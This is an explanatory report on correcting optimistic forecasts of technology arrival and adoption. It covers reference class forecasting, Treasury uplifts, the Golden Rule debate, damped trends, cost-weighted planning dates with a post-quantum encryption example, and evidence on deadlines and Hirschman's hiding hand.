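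The formula corrects the mistake of planning only for the most likely duration. In the earlier example of a battery with three stages left, planning that way gives a total of about 6 years, when the true median is 14.5. Suppose the engineers know the true distribution and choose a best case that only one stage in 20 beats (1.1 years) and a worst case that only one in 20 exceeds (14.9 years). The formula then gives a total of about 12 years. If they use one in 100 instead, the worst case is 26 years and the total rises to 17. The result depends heavily on how extreme the worst case is, which planners seldom specify.

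In practice, people's worst-case estimates are too optimistic. The thesis students' average estimates were 27.4 days for the best case, 33.9 for the most likely and 48.6 for the worst. The formula turns these into 35.3 days, but the students took 55.5. The correction added 1.4 days to their most likely estimate when it needed to add almost 22. No other weighting would have worked, because even the average worst case was a week too early. If the battery engineers placed their three figures as optimistically as the students did, the formula would give about 8 years, little more than half the true median.

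### Using the record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting replaces the planner's range with the spread of results in comparable past cases. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for large construction projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
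2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to get its most likely outcome.

Kahneman's textbook group had most of what it needed for such a forecast. An experienced colleague told them that about 40% of comparable teams gave up and that the others took seven to ten years. If those finishing times were evenly spread, half of all the teams finished within about 9.5 years, since half of all teams is 83% of the 60% that eventually finished. The colleague also thought this team was slightly below average, so there was no reason to expect it to be faster, though it finished in eight years.

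A planner's own guess may still contain useful information, so Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving it towards the average for similar projects, and moving it further when such guesses have predicted results poorly. Suppose similar projects took 8 years on average, the planner expects 3, and the correlation between past guesses and results is 0.4. A simple version of the correction gives 8 − 0.4 × (8 − 3), or 6 years.

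This version corrects too little if guesses are informative but consistently too early. The thesis students' predictions correlated at 0.77 with their results, so the formula would move the average guess of 34 days only to 39, still more than two weeks short. A forecaster with a record of past guesses can do better by measuring how far those guesses fell short and adding that amount to the new one.

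Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) for the British Department for Transport. It gives percentages, called uplifts, to add to a project's estimated cost. The less risk of an overrun the department will accept, the larger the uplift.

| Type of project | Past projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
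|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the uplifts to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for unforeseen costs and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The rail uplifts gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these might be too low, because the uplifts assume that construction is about to start and the tram was at an earlier stage. Flyvbjerg published his account before the line was built, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate.

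### The Treasury's figures for novel projects

Few organisations have 172 comparable projects on file. The UK government's *Green Book (2026)*, its guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to lengthen their estimates of how long a project will take, as well as raising its costs and lowering its benefits. They should base the adjustment on their own organisation's past errors. If they have no such record, they can use generic figures from HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*:

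| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1 to 4% | 2 to 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2 to 39% | 4 to 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1 to 20% | 3 to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3 to 25% | 6 to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10 to 54% | 10 to 200% |

New technology usually belongs in the last row, which covers manufactured equipment, software development and "leading edge" projects. If a developer promises a product in 24 months, the full uplift extends the estimate to 37 months.

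The upper figures are the *average* overruns of past projects, not worst cases, and are measured from the outline business case. A project that has received the full uplift can therefore still easily be late, and the Treasury warns that a project at an earlier stage may need a larger one. The figures come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, and the Treasury's page for the guidance, *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), lists no updates since its publication. The figures are still the official fallback in 2026.

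Officials start with the upper figure for the uplift and may reduce it as they bring the causes of delay under control. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital is expected to take 28 months to build, and adding the full uplift of 39% raises the estimate to 39 months. The managers then choose an experienced contractor, reuse a proven design, survey the site and improve the business case, which brings the estimate down to about 36 months. Ideally the uplift will have fallen to 2% by the time they sign the contract.

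According to a London School of Economics (LSE) blog post on HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, officials used plans for managing risks as a reason to cancel the adjustment, which made the estimates optimistic again. This is a serious weakness, because a plan for avoiding delay is the kind of evidence that misled the thesis students. The Treasury does, however, ask for independent checks that managers have dealt with a risk before anyone reduces the adjustment.

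### Which projects belong in the class?

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method of that name. Most comparisons favoured it. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design stage, but other statistical methods did better once the design was complete. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent reason to switch to it, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. A long study of one Danish megaproject found that the method didn't improve its cost estimates.

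Correcting for optimism can also do harm. In a study of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, reference class forecasting would have stopped some bad dams, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs. Most of the evidence in the review concerns costs, so it is less informative about how well the method corrects dates.

Critics' most serious objection for new technology is that the right reference class is hard to choose. A broad class provides plenty of data, but its projects may have little in common with the new one, while a narrow class is more relevant but may contain only a handful of cases. One study of 52 projects found that matching cases on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, since fewer cases were left.

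The smaller a reference class is, the less reliable a range estimated from it will be. If a new case comes from the same distribution as *n* earlier ones, the chance that it will fall outside their range is 2/(*n* + 1). For Flyvbjerg's 172 roads, that chance is about 1%. Gross and colleagues followed only four technologies for generating power, so a fifth technology would have a 40% chance of being faster or slower than all of them, even if it came from the same distribution.

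It is often unclear which reference class an emerging technology belongs to. A battery that stores solar power at home might belong with consumer and other end-use products, which took a median of 27 years from invention to wide use, or with power generation technologies, which took 43. Forecasters can therefore find a respectable reason to choose whichever class supports the date they favour.

Fusion power is an extreme case because nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to compare it with non-fusion projects of similar novelty and complexity. This seems better than comparing fusion only with other power stations, but forecasters still have to judge how novel and complex each project was. Other researchers give more weight to the most similar cases or use a formula to exclude poor matches. These approaches make the choice of comparison projects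 easier to check, though the forecaster still decides which characteristics matter.

A small experiment shows that close comparisons matter. Seven teams estimated software projects by adding up the parts, and their errors were about half those of teams that estimated the whole at once. But the two teams that could recall the details of a similar project did best, with errors 54% smaller than the seven teams'. An outside view without a real comparison was therefore worse than an inside view. The experiment covered only two projects, so the sizes of these gaps are unreliable.

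Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, but argues that most projects are new only to the organisation attempting them. He is probably right about trams and hospitals. His argument is much weaker for adoption forecasts, where the technology itself is often new.

The Cranfield review also reports that researchers disagree about what causes overruns. Some blame complexity and honest error more than optimism, and note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Forecasters can still use an uplift based on past results, because it works whatever caused the delays, provided the same causes continue.

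Manipulation could do more damage, because a sponsor who knows that officials will add an uplift can submit a lower estimate. If investors routinely added 50% to every launch schedule, a developer could cancel the correction by announcing a schedule one-third shorter. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the method is unlikely to work when people mislead on purpose, and proposes independent reviews and penalties for repeatedly producing misleading forecasts.

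### The Golden Rule of forecasting

Forecasters can correct a project's planned completion date, but an adoption forecast may start from a trend instead. In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) propose that every kind of forecast should be conservative, which they define as fitting what people already know about the present and the past, including which forecasting methods work.

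The three researchers began with a simpler idea, to forecast less change when the future is uncertain, but abandoned it because it led to contradictions. For example, if a poor country has just removed large barriers to trade, cutting its growth forecast ignores a good reason to expect faster growth. They make the same point about Moore's law. It had held for more than 50 years, so they considered a forecast of slower progress unconservative unless there was strong evidence that the causes had changed.

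The rule has a checklist of 28 guidelines in six groups. They cover how to define the problem, use expert judgement, extrapolate trends, build models of causes, combine forecasts and avoid unstructured adjustments at the end. Under one guideline, forecasters should use the longest relevant data series. In one study, forecasts from five years of data showed fertility rising, while forecasts from 30 years of data showed it declining, so a forecaster could get either result by choosing where the data started.

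Armstrong and colleagues found 105 papers with relevant experimental comparisons, and 102 of them supported the guidelines. Following a guideline reduced error by 31% on average. In *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, a reply to their critics, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) restate this result as an increase, saying that breaking a single guideline is likely to raise error by 44%. The two figures are consistent because an error cut from 100 to about 69 must rise by 44% to return to 100.

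The figure is much less reliable than it sounds. Seven of the 28 guidelines have no experimental evidence behind them, and another has a single study that doesn't measure the size of the effect. For ten of the other 20, the size of the effect comes from one paper each. The average weights every guideline equally, so a guideline with one paper counts as much as one with 14.

The guidelines with the least evidence showed the largest effects. Breaking one of the ten guidelines based on a single paper raised forecast error by about 54% on average, compared with about 35% for the ten based on more papers. Weighting each guideline by its number of papers gives an overall penalty of about 34%. That is still large, but it comes from many kinds of forecast, from sales of products like ice cream to elections, and few of the studies concern the spread of a new technology. It would also be wrong to multiply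 the penalties, because that would imply that breaking five guidelines makes the error six times as large, which nothing in the evidence supports.

People can also disagree about what counts as knowledge. Armstrong and Green had earlier judged that the IPCC's forecasts of dangerous global warming broke 72 of 89 relevant forecasting principles. Climate scientists could answer that the physics of greenhouse gases is the kind of established knowledge a conservative forecaster should use. The rule doesn't settle such disputes, so two people can both claim to follow it while making opposite forecasts.

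### Does the rule hold outside the average case?

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, broadly accept the advice but argue that it suits the "average" situation and can fail in particular ones. They tested several methods on 998 monthly series. ARIMA, which they did not regard as conservative, was second best in almost every group. On series where the methods' ranking was stable over time, it was about 35% more accurate than some simpler methods. They conclude that forecasters should study the data before choosing a method.

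In a second test, Fildes and Petropoulos forecast American petrol prices from four variables, including the price of crude oil. One guideline recommends moving the estimated effects of different variables closer together when the estimates are uncertain. They took this to the extreme, giving all four variables equal weight, and the forecasts got worse overall. With only 24 months of data, equal weights were slightly better for the next six months but 5.9% worse for the six after that.

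Green and colleagues reply that the most accurate method in the first test was the damped trend, which reduces a trend's effect over time and satisfies most of the relevant guidelines. But Fildes and Petropoulos had said that this method broke the rule by allowing for trends and seasons, though it followed the rule in other respects. The rule is hard to test because the two sides could not agree on whether the method was conservative.

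In another commentary, *The golden rule of forecasting*, Soyer and Hogarth (2015) question how widely the rule applies and stress the importance of highly improbable events, which a forecast based on the past can easily miss. Green and colleagues answer that models should include every factor known to be important, even one that has barely varied in the available data. They also warn against adjusting a forecast on a hunch that something unusual might happen. They think forecasters should estimate how likely different outcomes are, and decision-makers should then choose how much protection to buy.

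This is a good reason not to move a forecast merely because an error would be expensive, but it only partly answers the objection. A forecaster in 1980 could have included the price of mobile phones in a model and still not foreseen the break-up of AT&T. Forecasters usually allow for such surprises by widening the range, and Green and colleagues accept that researchers still need to find out whether the rule works for ranges. The ranges in Wagenvoort's adoption forecasts were too narrow until the researchers widened them.

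### Damped trends

Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, supports the rule but wants a statistical method, instead of the forecaster's judgement, to decide how far to reduce a trend. He developed that method with Eddie McKenzie in the 1980s, while working on inventory forecasts for the US Navy. It estimates the current level of a series and its current yearly increase, then forecasts *n* years ahead as

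level + increase × (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ)

The damping parameter φ, usually between 0 and 1, shrinks the forecast increase a little more each year. Software sets φ to the value that best fits past data, which is near 1 for a steady trend and lower for an erratic one. When φ is below 1, future increases total at most φ/(1 − φ) times the current one.

Suppose 20% of households own a product and the share is rising by two percentage points a year. The date when half of them will own it depends greatly on φ:

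| φ | Where the forecast levels off | Years until 50% of households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | it doesn't | 15 |
| 0.98 | above 100% | 18 |
| 0.95 | 58% | 30 |
| 0.9 | 38% | never |

Damping has a good record in business forecasting, reducing errors by an average of 12% across eight papers. In the Navy's inventory system, it would have allowed a 7% cut in stock, worth $30 million, or a 19% cut in the time customers waited for parts. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted the method to 3,003 series from a forecasting competition, it damped the trend in 84% of them and kept a strong trend in only about 12%.

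Most of those series did not track young technologies, whose yearly increases tend to grow for a while. In the earlier example, 2% of households own the product and adoption is growing at a rate of 0.3, so its share rose by about half a percentage point last year. After ten years, a straight line gives 7% of households and a damped trend with φ at 0.9 gives 5%. The S-curve gives 29% if the ceiling is 100%, and 16% even with a ceiling of only 25%. Damping the percentage growth rate instead of the yearly increase gives about 12%, which is closer to the S-curve figures but still too low.

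Gardner acknowledges the method may forecast too little growth for strongly trending series. He also thinks Armstrong and colleagues are too cautious in advising forecasters to damp trends when predicting further ahead than their data go back. He regularly forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and policy changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth.

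### When the past points to an early date

The Golden Rule calls for estimates based on the past, which can put adoption early or late. Past evidence supported a later date for driverless cars than the executives promised, but continued fast growth for solar power. When the IEA projected flat solar installations, it departed from that evidence as clearly as the car executives did. Adding ten years to a solar forecast for the sake of caution would also have broken the rule.

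A fast trend isn't a reason to expect fast growth forever. By 2026, China's move to market prices for solar power and the growing saturation of several large markets were good evidence that the causes of growth had changed, so a conservative forecaster would have lowered the forecast. In *Megamistakes*, a review of 30 years of forecasts about new technologies and markets, Schnaars advised particular suspicion of accelerating trends because they had produced the largest errors. His advice would have improved forecasts for many failed products but made forecasts for solar power worse, unless the forecaster also asked what was driving the growth.

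When an emerging technology has too few years of sales to show whether its trend is steady, Armstrong and colleagues suggest averaging its trend with those of similar products. They found one study that measured the benefit, in which forecasters used 13 weeks of sales figures for new medicines to predict the rest of the first year. Using the average growth of comparable medicines reduced the error by 43% compared with a standard marketing model. New medicines have many close predecessors, which is rarely true of a technology like fusion power.

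## Which date should a plan use when one error costs more than the other?

Even a well-corrected forecast leaves a range of possible dates, and someone who has to open a factory or replace a computer system must choose one. The best choice depends on both the forecast and the cost of being too early or too late. Different people often know these two things. An engineer may have a good idea of when a battery will be ready but no idea what an empty factory would cost its owner.

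### Choosing the date

Suppose each year of being ready too soon costs an amount *a*, and each year of being ready too late costs *b*. A planner who is considering whether to put the plan off by another year saves *a* if the technology still hasn't arrived, and loses *b* if it has. If F is the chance that the technology will have arrived by the planned date, postponing is worthwhile as long as

a × (1 − F) > b × F

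The planner should therefore keep postponing until the two sides are equal, which happens when

F = a / (a + b)

If each month that the planned date falls before the technology's arrival costs a, and each month that it falls after costs b, the best planning date is the one by which the chance of arrival is a/(a + b). When the two costs are equal, that chance is 50% and the best date is the median. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller uses the same calculation to decide how many copies to stock.

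The earlier example of a battery with three stages left had a median wait of 14.5 years. A lognormal distribution with that median and a spread of 0.51 closely describes the whole wait, assuming the battery arrives. If being early costs three times as much as being late, the formula gives 3/4, and the chance of arrival reaches 75% in about year 20. If being late costs nine times as much as being early, the formula gives 1/10, and the chance reaches 10% in about year 7.5. The same forecast therefore gives two prudent dates more than 12 years apart.

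The table shows the average cost of each choice, counting a year of the cheaper error as one unit.

| Ready in year | Average years too soon | Average years too late | Average cost if being early costs 3 times as much | Average cost if being late costs 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 10.5 |
| 14.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 24.1 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 12.2 | 53.2 |

Using the median date would cost the first planner only about a fifth more, but it would cost the second more than twice as much. The choice of date therefore matters most when one error costs much more than the other.

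The planner doesn't need to know the costs precisely. If being late costs 5 times as much as being early, the best date is about year 9, and if it costs 20 times as much, about year 6. If the spread were 0.8 instead of 0.51, the two prudent dates would move from years 7.5 and 20 to about years 5 and 25. Greater uncertainty is a reason to plan further from the median in whichever direction is safer, which may be earlier.

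The chance of failure matters more to a planner for whom being early is the worse error. In the earlier example, the battery had only a 42% chance of ever arriving, so its chance of arriving never reaches 75%, and this planner should not commit until it has passed some of its stages. A planner for whom being late is worse still has a date, but accounting for the chance of failure moves it from year 7.5 to about year 10.

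The formula also assumes that the planner chooses once and that costs build up steadily. A planner who can buy land now and decide on the building later can do better than the formula, because the forecast will improve in the meantime.

### Building before the customers arrive

Suppose an investor wants to open a factory for the new battery. An empty factory would cost £24 million a year in interest, maintenance and wages. Opening late would cost £8 million a year in lost profit, because rivals would serve the early buyers. Each year early would cost three times as much as each year late, so the factory should open in about year 20. If construction takes three years, it should start in year 17.

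Airbus invested heavily in developing the A380, the largest airliner ever to enter regular service, and in the factories to build it before it knew whether there would be enough customers. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) write in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* that cost overruns, delays and disappointing revenue on the aircraft put the company at risk and cost its top managers their jobs. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021, after 251 deliveries.

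Railways have a similar problem, since a company has to build the whole line before the first passenger can use it. In the data that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein collected, rail projects cost an average of 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers than expected in their first year. Projects that fell short in the first year also tended to fall short in later years, so the shortfall was probably not just a delay. Waiting longer to build would not have helped these lines much, because the forecasts were wrong about how many people would use them as well as when.

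An investor should sometimes prefer to be early. Craig McCaw bought mobile phone licences before their price soared, so waiting would have cost him more than buying early. If the battery investor's first customers would sign long contracts with whichever factory opened first, a year's delay might cost three times as much as a year with the factory standing empty. The best opening date would then be about year 10 instead of year 20, even though the battery itself had not changed.

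### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Banks, hospitals and websites protect data with public-key encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for "post-quantum" encryption, which relies on different mathematics.

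An organisation that waits until a quantum computer can break its encryption will be too late, because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have the machine. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) explains that the deadline for protecting a piece of data is the machine's arrival date minus the time the data must stay secret.

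The mathematician Michele Mosca, whose *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) asks whether the world will be ready, gave his name to a simple test. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and Z the number of years until someone can break it. An organisation has to act now if

X + Y > Z

*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that health records must stay secret for 25 to 50 years or more and take 2 to 5 years to move to new encryption. National security data must stay secret for 25 to 75 years or more and take 5 to 10 years or more to move. The migration times are engineering estimates. Even with the lowest figures, 25 years of secrecy and 2 years of migration, a health service has to act now if a quantum computer that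 can break current encryption is less than 27 years away.

Mosca's inequality requires a known value for Z, and the cost rule can supply one when Z is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecast for a code-breaking computer were the same as the battery forecast. An organisation that loses nine times as much by being late as by being early should set Z at 7.5 years. A shop that needs three years to switch and must keep its orders secret for one year can wait 3.5 years before starting. A hospital that also needs three years to switch but must protect its records for 25 should have started about 20 years ago. The hospital might feel less urgency if it used the median date, but a record it sends today has an 86% chance of becoming readable while it still needs to be secret.

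Switching early also has drawbacks, including the risk that the newer mathematics has an undiscovered flaw. Organisations can reduce this risk by using old and new encryption together, so that an attacker has to break both. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, calculate that one such combination makes a successful break twenty times less likely and adds only 2.3 kilobytes of data. Because this precaution makes switching early less risky, it moves the best date earlier.

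#### The announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But both moved up the replacement of their own encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

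The decision is consistent with their reassurance. The companies gave no date by which anyone could exploit the weaknesses, and they didn't need one to decide. If a late switch could expose years of private data while an early one mainly takes up engineers' time, even a small chance of an attack justifies switching early. But the companies are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how much sooner an attack is likely to come.

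Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had supported the US government's call to speed up the change. They gave no date of their own, which is reasonable because they hold very different data, so each has its own X and Y.

The discovery also shows how a planner can get Z wrong by forecasting the wrong event. These weaknesses are in the mathematics and were found without a quantum computer, although most discussion of Z concerned the arrival of one. Two months earlier, *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) reported finding no previous work that put the risks from ordinary and quantum attacks on a single scale for the same data. An organisation that had prepared for an early Z would have been better protected against either kind of attack.

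People who agree on a forecast can still recommend different dates. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* describes Baradziej's comparison of four kinds of model for timing the switch. The models' results differed because of how they represented the arrival of quantum computers, how heavily they discounted future costs, and whether they counted the recording of messages as a harm that is already happening. The last two are judgements about costs, so a better forecast would not settle them.

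### When forecasters add the caution themselves

A forecaster who publishes a later date because it is the safer assumption for an investor may harm other people who use the same forecast for decisions in which a late date is dangerous. They can't recover the original date unless they know how much time the forecaster added.

Safety margins also compound when several people add them. Suppose an engineer whose median is 14.5 years adds 25% to be safe and reports 18. A head of department, unaware of this, adds another 25% and reports 23. A finance director does the same and tells the board 28. Together, the three margins almost double the engineer's median (1.25³ = 1.95). By the engineer's estimate, there is a 90% chance that the battery will arrive before year 28.

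The harm is worse if the reader then applies the cost rule correctly. Suppose forecasts of the code-breaking computer go through the same three people, and a security planner takes year 28 as the median. The planner wants no more than a 10% risk of being late and, using the same spread, calculates that the new encryption must be ready by about year 15. That is roughly the original median, so the true risk is about 50%, even though three of the four people involved were trying to be careful.

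Adding time to correct a known bias, as an uplift does, is different because it moves the forecast towards the true median. But two people may correct the same bias without realising it. Recording the correction separately prevents this, because a later reader can see it and remove it.

It can make sense to give a single cautious date when the forecaster knows exactly who will use it and how much each error would harm them. Many managers will remember only one number, and the median is a poor one to remember if being late would be a disaster. But the forecaster should call the cautious date a planning date and keep the forecast available for everyone else. Most readers can find their own planning date from the median and the dates by which mass adoption has a 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% chance of happening.

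The cost rule depends on those outer dates, which are the least reliable part of a forecast. If the true spread were 0.8, a planner who chose year 7.5 to keep the risk at 10% would actually face a risk of about 20%. Forecasters whose past ranges were too narrow should widen their new ones for all their readers.

### Do optimistic dates do any good?

Some people defend optimistic dates, even when they prove wrong, because such dates get worthwhile projects started or make people work faster.

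#### Deadlines and effort

*Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016) applies a model of pleasant self-deception to deadlines. In the model, a binding deadline makes people start sooner while letting them go on believing that little work lies ahead. In an earlier version, *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (2008), a person has to complete two equally demanding halves of a task. In one example, the person's share of the work done in the first period is a quarter without a deadline, three-eighths with a self-imposed deadline, and half with one that someone else sets. In all three cases, the person believes the second half will take no work.

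The belief is equally wrong each time, so the deadline causes the difference. Optimism alone makes people start more slowly. The model therefore supports giving a team an early deadline, but not believing that the team will meet it.

An experiment described in the 2008 version had a similar result. Byram asked 66 people to predict how long they would take to fold a piece of origami, and offered about half of them more money for finishing quickly. The reward made that group more optimistic, with a prediction of 6.7 minutes compared with 10.1 for the others, but both groups took 9.8 minutes.

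In other experiments the prediction did change behaviour. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on time*, nudged people towards earlier or later predictions. This changed when they finished tasks done in one sitting, but not tasks that took several sessions. Developing a new battery takes years of work over many sessions, so an optimistic date is unlikely to speed it up much in this way.

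The best-known evidence that deadlines help has been retracted. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people who had to hand in one proofreading task a week did better than people with a single deadline after three weeks, a result Brunnermeier and colleagues cited as support for their model. The journal withdrew the paper in September 2026 after a failed replication and an analysis that found signs of tampering in the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Wertenbroch, who had asked for the retraction, accepted that much or all of the data were false.

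In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants and doubled the pay. Deadlines barely affected performance, and a nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier gave the same result. Many participants never finished, and even those with evenly spaced deadlines handed in only 52% of the tasks.

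Hyndman and Bisin describe a study by Burger and colleagues in which participants could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. About 40% of those with weekly targets succeeded, and more than 60% of those without. A person who misses one strict target may have no reason to continue, whereas someone with a single final deadline can still catch up. In Bisin and Hyndman (2020), *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, students chose to set themselves deadlines, but these did not raise completion rates.

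These experiments used students and small payments, so they can't rule out that an ambitious date helps a company. A public date may attract staff or persuade suppliers to prepare. But a company can set its engineers an ambitious target of 2028 while telling suppliers that it expects to launch in 2031. So even if an ambitious target makes engineers work harder, that is no reason to publish 2028 as a forecast.

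#### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a different defence in *Development Projects Observed* (1967). He argued that planners are often fortunate to underestimate difficulties, because they would never start if they knew how hard the work would be. Once committed, they discover solutions that they had also underestimated. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand" because it hides the difficulties until people can overcome them.

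Hirschman based the idea on 11 projects, including a large paper mill in Pakistan. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested it on 2,062 infrastructure projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually have exceeded their estimates by more than costs did. But on average, costs were 39% higher than planned and benefits, measured by use in the first year, were 10% lower. Of the 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits, 22% fit Hirschman's pattern.

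Some projects went over budget but exceeded their expected benefits by even more. A light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany cost 78% more than planned, but its benefits were 158% higher than estimated. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned, and its benefits were 90% higher. Someone who studied only these cases would find Hirschman's theory convincing.

Lavagnon Ika, a critic of the test, asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects and reached the opposite conclusion. In Ika's data, the hiding hand was four times as common as higher costs combined with lower benefits. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, objects that supervisors were recalling how well their own projects had gone. He also objects that Ika counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success, and he is right that random answers would therefore have produced more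 successes than failures. Measured costs and use are better evidence than such ratings. Flyvbjerg also reports that several of the projects Hirschman had considered successful, including the paper mill, failed soon after the book came out.

The test does not fully refute Hirschman, because a project can cost more and deliver less than planned and still be worth building. Suppose a planner estimates that a project's benefits will be twice its costs. If costs turn out 39% higher and benefits 10% lower, the benefits are still about 1.3 times the costs. An accurate estimate would also have favored building, so the optimism made no difference to the decision.

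Optimism helps only if an accurate estimate would have stopped a worthwhile project, for example because officials demand a high ratio of benefits to costs before approving a project, or because nobody can foresee the benefits. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data cover projects that went ahead, so we can't tell from them how many good projects a realistic estimate would have prevented. The same optimism lets bad projects through. If the planner estimates benefits at 1.3 times costs and makes the same errors, the true ratio is 0.84 and the project loses money.
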